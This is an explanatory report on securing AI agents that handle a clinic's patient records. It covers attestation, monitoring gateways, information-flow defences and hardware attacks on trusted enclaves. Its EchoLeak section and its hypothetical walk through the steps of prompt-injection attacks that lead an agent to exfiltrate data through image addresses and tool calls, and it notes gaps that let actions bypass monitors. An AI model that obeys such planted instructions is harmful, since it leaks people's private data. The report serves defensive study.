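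A program on each machine records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, makes a connection, sends data or starts another program. Every second, it signs these observations as a bundle and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, block its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

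On a server with 256 processor cores, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took a median of half a second because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time. In worst-case tests that did nothing but open and read files, opening took 24 per cent longer and reading took 28 per cent longer.

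By the time of detection, the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. These figures sound reassuring, but a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis fit into 50 bytes. They also depend on how fast the test attacks sent data. A patient file of 200 pages contains roughly 600 kilobytes of plain text, and a connection of 10 megabits per second could send it in

600 kB ÷ 1,250 kB/s ≈ 0.5 s

AEGIS would therefore let the clinic learn of a leak quickly and stop it from continuing. To prevent the first leak, the clinic would still need a check that blocks the request before it leaves.

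Further tests in a simulation compared AEGIS with four simpler defences, none of which caught more than two of the four attacks. AEGIS caught all four when it used an optional list of known injection patterns, but the list is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the attack through a compromised tool. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb for a result of zero.

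AEGIS and Proof-of-Guardrail both use the word "attestation", but their evidence depends on trusting different things. AEGIS assumes that the machine's kernel, the recording program and the scheduler are trustworthy. A cluster's owner can use it to check an agent, but because the owner controls all three, a customer cannot use it to check the owner. The clinic would get independent evidence only if the recording program were part of a measured enclave image. Even then, the program would record where a search went and how much data it contained, but not whether the text named a patient.

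### Receipts for outsiders: the proposals from OPAQUE

The clinic may later have to show a regulator or a patient how it handled the records. Omega keeps a log for this purpose, but each system has its own format. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, has proposed common formats. In June 2026 it released Agent Manifest, which describes an agent before it runs, and Confidential MCP, which checks and records the agent's tool calls (OPAQUE, 2026). The resulting record uses the TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) format.

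Agent Manifest is a signed list of up to ten things that define an agent. According to *Agent Manifest SDK*, the software's page on the Python package index (PyPI), these include the standing instructions, the policy, the permitted tools, the model, the approved state of the memory and any human approvals. A verifier can detect that one of them has changed or that the manifest has expired. The manifest contains a hash for a model on the user's own machine but only the version for a model behind an outside service, so a verifier cannot use it to detect that the service has quietly swapped the model. The software also ranks hardware by level, on a scale designed by OPAQUE that places its own runtime above AMD's and Intel's enclaves.

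Confidential MCP is a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AgenTrust's project description, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the gateway measures its code, policy and settings before it handles any call, and attests again whenever it loads a new policy. OpenShell's documentation describes no such link between the hardware's report and the policy in force. For each tool call, Confidential MCP decides whether to allow it, refuse it or remove part of it, and adds the decision to a chain of hashes, much as a TPM adds start-up measurements to its register. Changing or removing an earlier entry changes the last hash, which the gateway signs in a TRACE record.

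The gateway has three modes. By default it blocks forbidden calls. In advisory mode it logs them but lets them through, and in silent mode it evaluates the policy without logging or blocking. A regulator who reads only that the gateway evaluated the clinic's policy would not know whether it blocked any searches. The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) has a field for the mode, along with the hash of the policy, the measurement of the enclave and a hash of the tool calls. The regulator should check the mode field first.

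A record can also be correct but omit the action that mattered. If the enclave agent can reach the internet without the gateway, a search sent that way never enters the chain, and the hashes still match. The clinic has to block every other route and prove that it did. The gateway still produces a signed record in software mode, which needs no special hardware, but whoever controls the machine could have forged that record.

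Imran Siddique, who leads the work at OPAQUE, is more careful about these limits than the company's chief executive, who claims that TRACE can "prove what [models and agents] actually did" (OPAQUE (2026)). In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) says that a record currently covers only the gateway: which tools the agent called, the policy decisions and which policy was loaded. It does not yet cover the tool server's response, and it cannot prove that the policy is the right one. He adds that physical attacks on the hardware can expose the attestation keys, which would let an attacker forge a record that looks genuine.

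The gateway normally produces one record per session, but the clinic can ask for one per call. Siddique argues that per-call records suit the July 2026 version of MCP better, because any request can now go to any copy of a server and no single component has to see the whole session. Per-call records would also let the clinic show a regulator one disputed search without disclosing how many others there were that day.

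### How much outside support the formats have

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, agreed to govern TRACE independently of any vendor. Its announcement names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates as collaborators, and reports almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. It also said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

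None of these announcements reports an independent security review. Download counts include automated downloads and do not show that anyone has examined the code. The collaborators include companies whose chips the format relies on. The strongest technical evidence so far is the project's own tests, in which its verifier accepted genuine reports from an AMD machine at Microsoft and an Intel machine at Google. Siddique says the project has not yet validated the TPM route in the same way. The project describes Confidential MCP as a preview that may still change, so a clinic could try the formats but should not yet rely on them for its legal defence.

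Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists risks that remain when using the toolkit, which Agent Manifest extends. They include policies that are valid but too permissive, people who approve unsafe actions under time pressure, and tools that cause harm within their permitted scope. The toolkit also controls tool calls but not the knowledge that agents take in and pass on. A signed record of the clinic's policy would not fix any of these weaknesses.

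Proposals differ on what a record should contain. Confidential MCP's entries give the tool, the class of data and the decision. This protects patients, but it does not let a regulator check whether the filter was right. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a fuller signed format with messages, tool calls and the model's recorded reasoning. An expert could then read the text of a search and judge the filter's decision. But the clinic would have to protect the record as carefully as the patient file, because it might contain the same names.

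Records cover only past actions, but a clinic needs evidence before it chooses an agent. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that an agent can declare one capability and execute another without anything in the delegation chain detecting it. Its AgentTrust framework, which is separate from the similarly named AgenTrust, gives agents artificial tasks and compares their behaviour with their declarations. The clinic could do the same by putting a made-up patient's name in a referral letter, running the appeal and searching the outgoing queries for that name. This test can reveal that a filter misses names, which a valid signature cannot.

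## An instruction hidden in data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker can put an instruction in a referral letter, just as the clinic can put a made-up name in one to test a filter. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a stranger could control a company's Microsoft 365 Copilot this way with a single email. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official number is CVE-2025-32711.

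No step of the EchoLeak attack required access to protected memory, so a similar attack could succeed between two machines that both attest correctly. Microsoft did not present Copilot as an enclave system, however, and EchoLeak did not break an enclave.

### How one email got data out

Copilot searches the organisation's data for text that seems relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack had five steps:

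1. The attacker emails an employee. The text addresses a human reader and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and puts them all into one prompt.
3. The model follows the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and write it into the web address of an image.
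4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page accepts images only from approved addresses, but one of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The service passes the data on to the attacker's server.

To make retrieval more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instruction in each. Aim Labs also wrote that the reader should not refer to the email, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as the source.

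The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to use Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's (2025) account of its defences, which does not mention EchoLeak, describes sensitivity labels and rules that keep Copilot away from chosen files. These controls would probably not have blocked the instruction, but they could have limited what it reached.

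Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw publicly. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of none harmed by an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

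Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak as evidence that such threats are "operational rather than hypothetical". The attack worked against a widely used product, but only researchers are known to have carried it out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He considers any system at risk if it combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, and the clinic's enclave agent meets all three conditions.

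Fixing one attack path does not remove the general problem. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced a fix for another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft rated critical and scored 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the security company Varonis had chained three bugs to steal emails and files. The attack, called SearchLeak, needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link.

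### The same attack between two sound machines

Suppose the clinic's office server supports realms, so both agents can attest. Both machines are genuine and run approved software, and the encrypted channel between them ends inside the attested environments. The enclave agent may also ask the guideline service to fetch the full text of a guideline from a web address. An attacker has planted an instruction in a page that the service returns.

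| Step | Who acts, and with which credential | Why attestation and encryption do not stop it | Which policy rule could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave agent retrieves the page and reads the instruction | Enclave agent, with the clinic's key for the guideline service | The page comes from the real service over a secure connection | None, because the appeal needs guidelines |
| It asks the local agent for the patient's whole file | Enclave agent, with the key that authenticates its messages | The request really comes from the approved enclave | A limit on which parts of a file an appeal may use |
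| The local agent sends the file | Local agent, with its login for the patient records | The file goes to a genuine enclave | The same limit, enforced on the office server |
| The enclave agent asks the service to fetch a web address that contains the patient's details | Enclave agent, with the key for the guideline service | The request goes to an approved service | The de-identification filter, or a list of web addresses that the service may fetch |

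The clinic's rule on records does not help, because the records went to an approved enclave, which the rule allows. The rule on outside tools applies only at the last step, and the attacker can tell the model to encode the patient's name in a form the filter doesn't recognise. A list of permitted web addresses is more reliable. Omega's policy engine could enforce one, but OpenShell's rules for MCP tools cannot yet.

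The limit on the file is also useful because ordinary code can enforce it without interpreting any text. If an appeal is allowed to use only the diagnosis, the failed treatments and their dates, an attacker who gets past every other check still cannot obtain the psychiatric notes.

The instruction could also bypass the tools by making the enclave agent put a remote image in the draft, with the patient's details in the image's address. The draft would return over the encrypted channel, and when a doctor opened the draft, a program on the office server would try to load the image. This is the closest parallel to EchoLeak. The leak would start on the clinic's machine, outside the enclave's policy enforcement point, so the clinic should display drafts as plain text or block remote content.

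A leak through the guideline service would be harder for the clinic to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company security software might have no record of it. The clinic's office firewall would likewise miss the enclave agent's requests, and the cloud operator could not read their encrypted content, so a useful log would have to come from inside the enclave.

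Attestation also affects how quickly the clinic gets a repair. Microsoft could fix Copilot for all customers at once, but if a repair changes the enclave's measured image, the clinic must first add the new measurement to its approved list and remove the old one.

### The confused deputy and the lost intent

The local agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker has no login for the patient records, but the local agent does, and it acts on a request that came from the attacker's page. Ravia compares EchoLeak to an attack on a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights, no matter who starts it. Someone with few rights can exploit such a program to reach protected files.

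Attestation can reveal a deputy whose measured code someone has altered. Here both agents run exactly the code the clinic approved. A better safeguard is to base the decision on everyone who influenced the request and not only on the agent that sent it. If *P*(*s*) is the set of actions that source *s* may trigger, and sources *s*₁ to *s*ₖ shaped the request, the permitted actions are

*P*(request) = *P*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*s*ₖ)

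If a doctor and a web page both influenced a request to release a whole file, the request should fail, because only the doctor is allowed to trigger that release. However, it is hard to tell which sources influenced a request. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in MCP, notes that many implementations hold data, tool descriptions and instructions in a single context without strong isolation. A cautious system therefore has to assume that any text the model has read may have influenced its next request.

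Forough and colleagues trace the problem to how agents receive authority. In ordinary cloud software, one service calls another with a credential that lists what the caller may do, and code checks that list. An agent's authority comes partly from natural language, namely its standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. The model cannot reliably tell a legitimate sentence from a planted one by its form. An attacker can therefore change what the agent tries to do without stealing a password or bypassing a login.

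Delegation makes this worse because each agent restates the task. A doctor may ask the local agent to appeal the refusal using only what the insurer needs. The local agent asks the enclave agent to draft the appeal and request more of the file if necessary. After reading the planted page, the enclave agent asks for the whole file. Every message is authentic and unaltered in transit, but the local agent left out the doctor's restriction, and the attacker exploited that omission through the enclave agent's request.

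The restriction could also be lost in the same way without an attacker. Attesting every agent in the chain would not prevent the loss, and Forough and colleagues know of no standard mechanism that would detect it.

The clinic can protect part of the doctor's intent by recording it in a signed form instead of prose. The form, created when the doctor gives approval, could list the patient's number, the parts of the file and the tools that the agents may use, and an expiry time. Code beside each agent would check every request against the form, and neither agent could extend what it permits. This would limit the attacker's options, but it could not ensure that the appeal makes the argument the doctor wanted.

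### Making the model harder to fool

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. Spotlighting, a probabilistic method, marks or encodes outside text and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Prompt Shields, another probabilistic method, is a classifier trained on known attacks. Microsoft describes detecting planted instructions with certainty as an open research problem and designs its systems assuming that some attacks will get through.

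A low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each planted page had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 pages would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Microsoft therefore also uses fixed restrictions, such as blocking certain links and images in answers, and requires a person's approval for some actions. EchoLeak shows that a fixed restriction can also fail if the filter misses a way of writing a link.

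### AttestMCP: authenticating tools and messages

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the version of MCP it analyses. Tool servers can claim any permissions unchecked. A server can also send the agent's model a prompt in the same format as a user's message. Finally, the protocol sets no boundary between servers, so text from one can trigger a call to another.

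Their extension, AttestMCP, makes four changes:

- A certificate authority signs a list of each server's permitted capabilities.
- Every message carries a code that authenticates the sender and content, plus a timestamp and a random number against replays.
- Prompts from a server carry a label with their origin.
- Data may pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

Despite the name, AttestMCP does not measure a server's code with an enclave.

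Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five tool servers and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they ran equivalent tools through direct function calls. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
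| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompt sent by a server | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the agent had stored the server's certificate, which is negligible next to a model's response time. Restricting data transfers between servers had a larger effect. In a separate comparison, agents completed 94.2 per cent of tasks with no restrictions, 87.4 per cent when users had to approve each transfer, and 61.8 per cent when the system blocked all transfers.

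That comparison also casts doubt on the best result in the table. Attacks between servers succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time with user approval and 8.7 per cent with a complete block. AttestMCP uses approval by default, but the reported success rate for these attacks against it is also 8.7 per cent, and Maloyan and Namiot do not explain the match. If the figure comes from the complete block, the much lower rate of completed tasks applies too. The results also assume that users read every request carefully, although the paper warns that people who see many prompts may click "Allow" out of habit.

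AttestMCP would help the clinic detect a fake guideline server or an altered response. It would not recognise the planted page as an attack, because a genuine server with a valid certificate sent it. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining 12.4 per cent to instructions in legitimately retrieved content and say that no protocol can solve this problem. AttestMCP also offers little protection when a user installs a malicious server that never claimed to support it. The tests used models from 2024 and included no attacks designed to defeat AttestMCP, so the rates may differ for current agents and determined attackers.

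### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents a retrieved document from determining what the agent does next. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which cannot call tools, reads the documents and extracts information. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

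The interpreter also tags each piece of information with its sources and the parties allowed to read it. Before every tool call, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy, which allows or refuses the call. These checks are needed because an attacker who cannot change the plan may still be able to change the data it uses.

For the insurance appeal, the plan might be to fetch the diagnosis and failed treatments, search for guidelines and write the draft. The planning model never receives the planted page, so the page cannot add a request for the whole file. If the plan includes opening a link from the page, the attacker could supply that link. But the patient's details would carry a tag listing only the clinic and the approved enclave as readers, so the policy could block any request that would send them to the guideline service.

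A sandbox offers less protection here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message because of where its contents came from, while allowing other emails.

However, the clinic's legitimate search also needs information from the patient's file. The de-identification filter must therefore be allowed to add the guideline service to the permitted readers after it cleans a search term. If the filter misses an identifying detail, the tags will let it out. CaMeL reduces the number of paths the clinic must watch, but this one still depends on how well the filter removes identifying details.

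The plan also has to anticipate what the agent will need. If a guideline refers to another document, the agent can follow the reference only if the plan allows for it or someone authorises a new plan. CaMeL also cannot stop a planted page from supplying false information. The extracting model could output the false claim that a guideline no longer recommends the patient's treatment, and the agent would put this in the appeal without breaking any rule.

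*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the restricted Python in which CaMeL writes its plans, because some of the language's features make a plan hard to check before it runs. This weakens the guarantees about where data can flow. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, for advance checking. For the clinic, such a rule could require the filter to run before every search. Temporal logic can also express liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, such as the delivery of a draft. That matters when an appeal has a deadline, because an agent that refuses every risky step may never finish.

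### FIDES: labels that follow the data

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed a related approach called FIDES, which they describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental version for developers who use the company's Agent Framework. It gives every text an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or, for the most sensitive data, user identity).

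When the model has read several texts, FIDES applies the strictest label of each kind to the whole context. Let *I* be 1 if any text is untrusted and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be the highest confidentiality level. Each tool *t* has a limit *a*(*t*), which is 1 if the tool accepts untrusted content and 0 if it does not, and a maximum confidentiality level *k*(*t*). FIDES permits a call if

*I* ≤ *a*(*t*) and *C* ≤ *k*(*t*)

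Otherwise it blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a public bug report with a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The agent is allowed to open the file, but this makes its context private, so FIDES stops it from posting a public comment even if the model does not recognise the attack.

The same rule would cause trouble for the clinic if the guideline search accepted only public content and the tool for requesting records rejected untrusted content. If the enclave agent received the records first, its context would be private and it could no longer search. If it searched first and read the results directly, its context would become untrusted and it could no longer request records. The clinic could run the search as a separate task, let the filter relabel cleaned search terms as public, or ask staff to approve each exception.

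By default, FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context and, when the agent needs a summary, sends the text to a separate model that has no tools. This protects the main model from the planted wording, but it requires a second model call and the agent has to work from summaries. The clinic's agent could then miss a guideline condition that the appeal depends on.

Microsoft's announcement includes no measurements of security, speed or completed tasks. Microsoft does acknowledge a risky default in FIDES, which treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool. An unlabelled connection to the patient records would therefore let the enclave agent send names to the guideline service, and every request would pass the check. Correct labels would prevent this, but they would not ensure the draft is accurate, so a doctor still has to compare its claims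 with the patient's file and the original guidelines before the draft goes to the insurer.

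## Attacks on the hardware behind attestation: TEE.fail and related work

A doctor can catch a false claim by comparing the draft with the patient's file, but cannot tell whether the draft came from a real enclave. The clinic relies on an attestation key to verify that, and the key is supposed to stay inside the hardware. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that exposed protected memory with cheap equipment. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, also extracted an attestation key and used it to forge attestation evidence.

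### Three attacks on server memory

An enclave's encrypted data travel between the processor and the memory modules over the memory bus. All three attacks insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two memory addresses point to the same location (aliasing). TEE.fail, by largely the same researchers, extends WireTap's method to DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

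| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access and control of the server's software | The same | The same |
| Result | A key that signs forged SGX evidence | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory, and a compromise of SEV-SNP | A key that signs forged SGX and TDX evidence, and secret keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

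The main obstacle for an outsider is getting access to the server. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* explains that both DDR4 teams assumed an attacker with full control of the server's software and hardware. A cloud operator already has this control. Equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of a memory interposition setup at about $170,000, while its own setup used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

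*TEE Anchor* traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to deterministic memory encryption. If *k* is the memory key, *a* the physical address and *d* the data, the processor stores

*C* = Enc(*k*; *a*, *d*)

The same data at the same address therefore always produce the same ciphertext. An observer who learns which ciphertext belongs to which value can recognise that value later without knowing *k*. This works best when there are few possible values, as in some steps of a cryptographic calculation. The WireTap researchers, quoted in the forum post *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, say they cannot decrypt arbitrary memory but can recover enough to break cryptographic software. Free text, such as a letter, would probably be harder to recover than a key, though an attacker who steals a key may be able to use it to read the text.

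### The chip makers' responses

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, a limit it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a vulnerability number. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position and lists the affected processors: fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine.

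In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise puts physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and says it plans no mitigation. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops a malicious hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone who reads the memory bus directly.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that can provide some protection against the aliasing used in Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, so it does not help against WireTap and TEE.fail, which recover secrets by reading data. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack from the same team, but Battering RAM evades the processor's start-up check for aliases.

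### What a stolen attestation key allows

TEE.fail extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can run ordinary software on an unprotected computer and sign any evidence they choose, including the approved measurement, a current firmware version, the clinic's nonce and a hash of their own connection key. The local agent's checks of the signature, image, nonce and channel binding all pass, so it sends the records to a machine where the attacker can copy them.

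A relay attack needs a live enclave to supply genuine evidence, but here the attacker forges the evidence. Channel binding therefore offers no protection, even if it ties the evidence to a key used for only one connection. The attacker still has to receive the clinic's traffic and pass the ordinary identity check. A cloud operator may pass this check, because certificate authorities often issue a certificate to whoever controls the server at an address. Designs that replace the certificate with attestation evidence don't have this check.

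Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's evidence for a real application that served as a front end to a language model, and presented NVIDIA evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. The application passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running without any enclave protection. This is the closest published parallel to a false enclave agent. The researchers did not have to break the GPU's memory protection, because nothing reliably tied the GPU's evidence to the machine that presented it.

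Omega includes a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, which normally prevents an attacker from substituting a report from another GPU. But an attacker who can sign the processor's report can insert the hash of any GPU report they have obtained. Apple's rule that evidence must come from two independent vendors helps only if the second piece of evidence proves that it comes from the same machine as the first.

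### Stealing a key and reading one machine's data

An attacker can read the clinic's records directly only by attaching the device to the server that is processing them. But a stolen attestation key can come from any machine that the clinic's policy accepts, including one in another country, and the theft may predate the clinic's contract. Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, that someone could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before the processor is installed.

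On AMD, TEE.fail is a data-reading attack. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of such flaws, credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but the paper claims this only for Intel.

Data read from one machine can still expose many others if they share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, gives every participating server the same master key. TEE.fail extracted one server's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. The attack did not require an attestation key. The clinic can limit such damage by releasing a different key for each appeal, so an attacker who reads one enclave does not obtain the records from earlier appeals.

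### Newer attacks, and what still applies

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* presented an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no interposer. Using software alone, the researchers took control of the security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives a separate attestation signing key for each firmware version. An attacker with the seed can therefore sign attestation reports as if the machine were fully updated, whatever firmware it is running.

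SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks but includes a hostile host, so it covers this attack, which a cloud operator could run without sending anyone into the data centre. A repair might prevent further extractions, but anyone who already has a seed would still have it. The clinic's safest response is to reject all evidence from Milan processors, which it can recognise because AMD's certificates identify the product line.

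Local hardware can also be attacked. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used memory aliasing to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone on Arm processors, starting from an ordinary program without kernel access. Many phones keep the keys for doctors' approvals in TrustZone, so a clinic that accepts such approvals should also consider which phones it trusts. The attack does not show that Arm's newer realms have the same weakness.

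For a clinic choosing a server in late 2026, the position is roughly as follows.

| Published result | Hardware it concerns | State of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Xeon with DDR4 | No fix planned |
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Xeon and AMD servers with DDR4 | Newer Xeons offer an integrity mode against aliasing |
| TEE.fail | Xeon generations four to six, AMD Zen 5 | No firmware fix possible for Intel, none planned by AMD |
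| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | EPYC Milan | Extracted seeds remain usable unless verifiers reject the chips |
| *DisARMed* | Arm processors with TrustZone | Depends on the device and on who can reach its memory |

A passed firmware check is thus no protection against TEE.fail, because the machine in the demonstration would have passed it.

### The dispute over physical access

Chip makers have a reasonable argument for excluding physical attacks. They designed server enclaves for data centres, where guards, cameras and locked rooms keep strangers away from the machines. Protecting memory against the machine's owner also reduces performance and capacity. The older SGX for personal computers encrypted memory in a way that resisted these attacks, but supported at most 512 megabytes, according to Chuang and colleagues. The server version supports up to a terabyte.

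Critics reply that customers buy enclaves because they do not want to trust the data centre operator. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate the company that runs the chip from both the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if security depends on the operator controlling physical access. Chuang and colleagues found the widest security gap in blockchain networks that let anyone with valid attestation evidence join, wherever their machine is located. In those networks, the machine's owner can be the attacker, as with the self-hosted model on the clinic's premises.

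The engineer at Ritual concedes the critics' main point but argues that large data centres are hard to attack physically. Anyone attaching an interposer has to get past guards and biometric locks, work on a live server and retrieve the results, and several people would probably know about it. A quieter attack could come through firmware, or through a government order that forbids the operator to tell its customer. The same article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple and who calls excluding the host from the trust boundary a bad idea. In her view, confidential computing is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

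How well the clinic is protected depends on the attacker. The data centre's physical security and the enclave reinforce each other against a burglar or a single curious employee. But physical security doesn't stop an operator that decides as a company to read the records, because the operator employs the guards. Both sides in the dispute could agree on that, and they differ mainly on whether vendors make this limit clear enough when they advertise protection from the cloud provider.

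### Evidence of who holds the machine

The most developed remedy adds a statement about custody to the attestation. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, an Internet-Draft from Intel, propose that a machine's owner sign the machine's unique identifier together with the owner's name. A verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence:

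accept only if ID(evidence) = ID(endorsement) and the signer is on the list of trusted owners

Evidence signed with a key from an attacker's own server would fail, because no trusted owner has endorsed that server. The draft dates from July 2026, and the tools are still incomplete. The moderator Benny_Intel announced on Intel's forum that the first version of Intel's tool extracts the identifiers. Generating the signed endorsements is a further step. Ritual said in its review that it knew of no equivalent for AMD.

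The same review, written before the draft, compared what cloud providers already offered.

| Provider | Evidence of custody | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nitro Enclaves | Amazon signs the attestation itself | No protection from an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | A certificate chain shows that the machine runs in Azure | The hardware measures Microsoft's own software layer, which outsiders cannot rebuild |
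| Google Cloud, TDX and SEV-SNP machines | None, though Google was reportedly working on it | Someone could run Google's published firmware elsewhere and obtain similar evidence |
| OVH and OpenMetal | None | The evidence does not distinguish their servers from an attacker's |

For companies whose operator will not sign anything, the Proof of Cloud project has witnesses confirm in person that a provider holds a particular machine. The review found only this first level of verification in operation, and no public register that others could query. A planned second level, following the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025), would use a TPM to link the hardware's identity to the running machine. Checking every processor in person would be slow for a large cloud, but a clinic that rents one server could reasonably ask for a check.

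Chuang and colleagues also describe a stricter option, in which users accept only individual processors they know to be in a secure place. Keys stolen from far fewer machines would then be useful to an attacker. This option also makes repairs harder, because the clinic must approve a replacement processor before its enclave agent can resume work.

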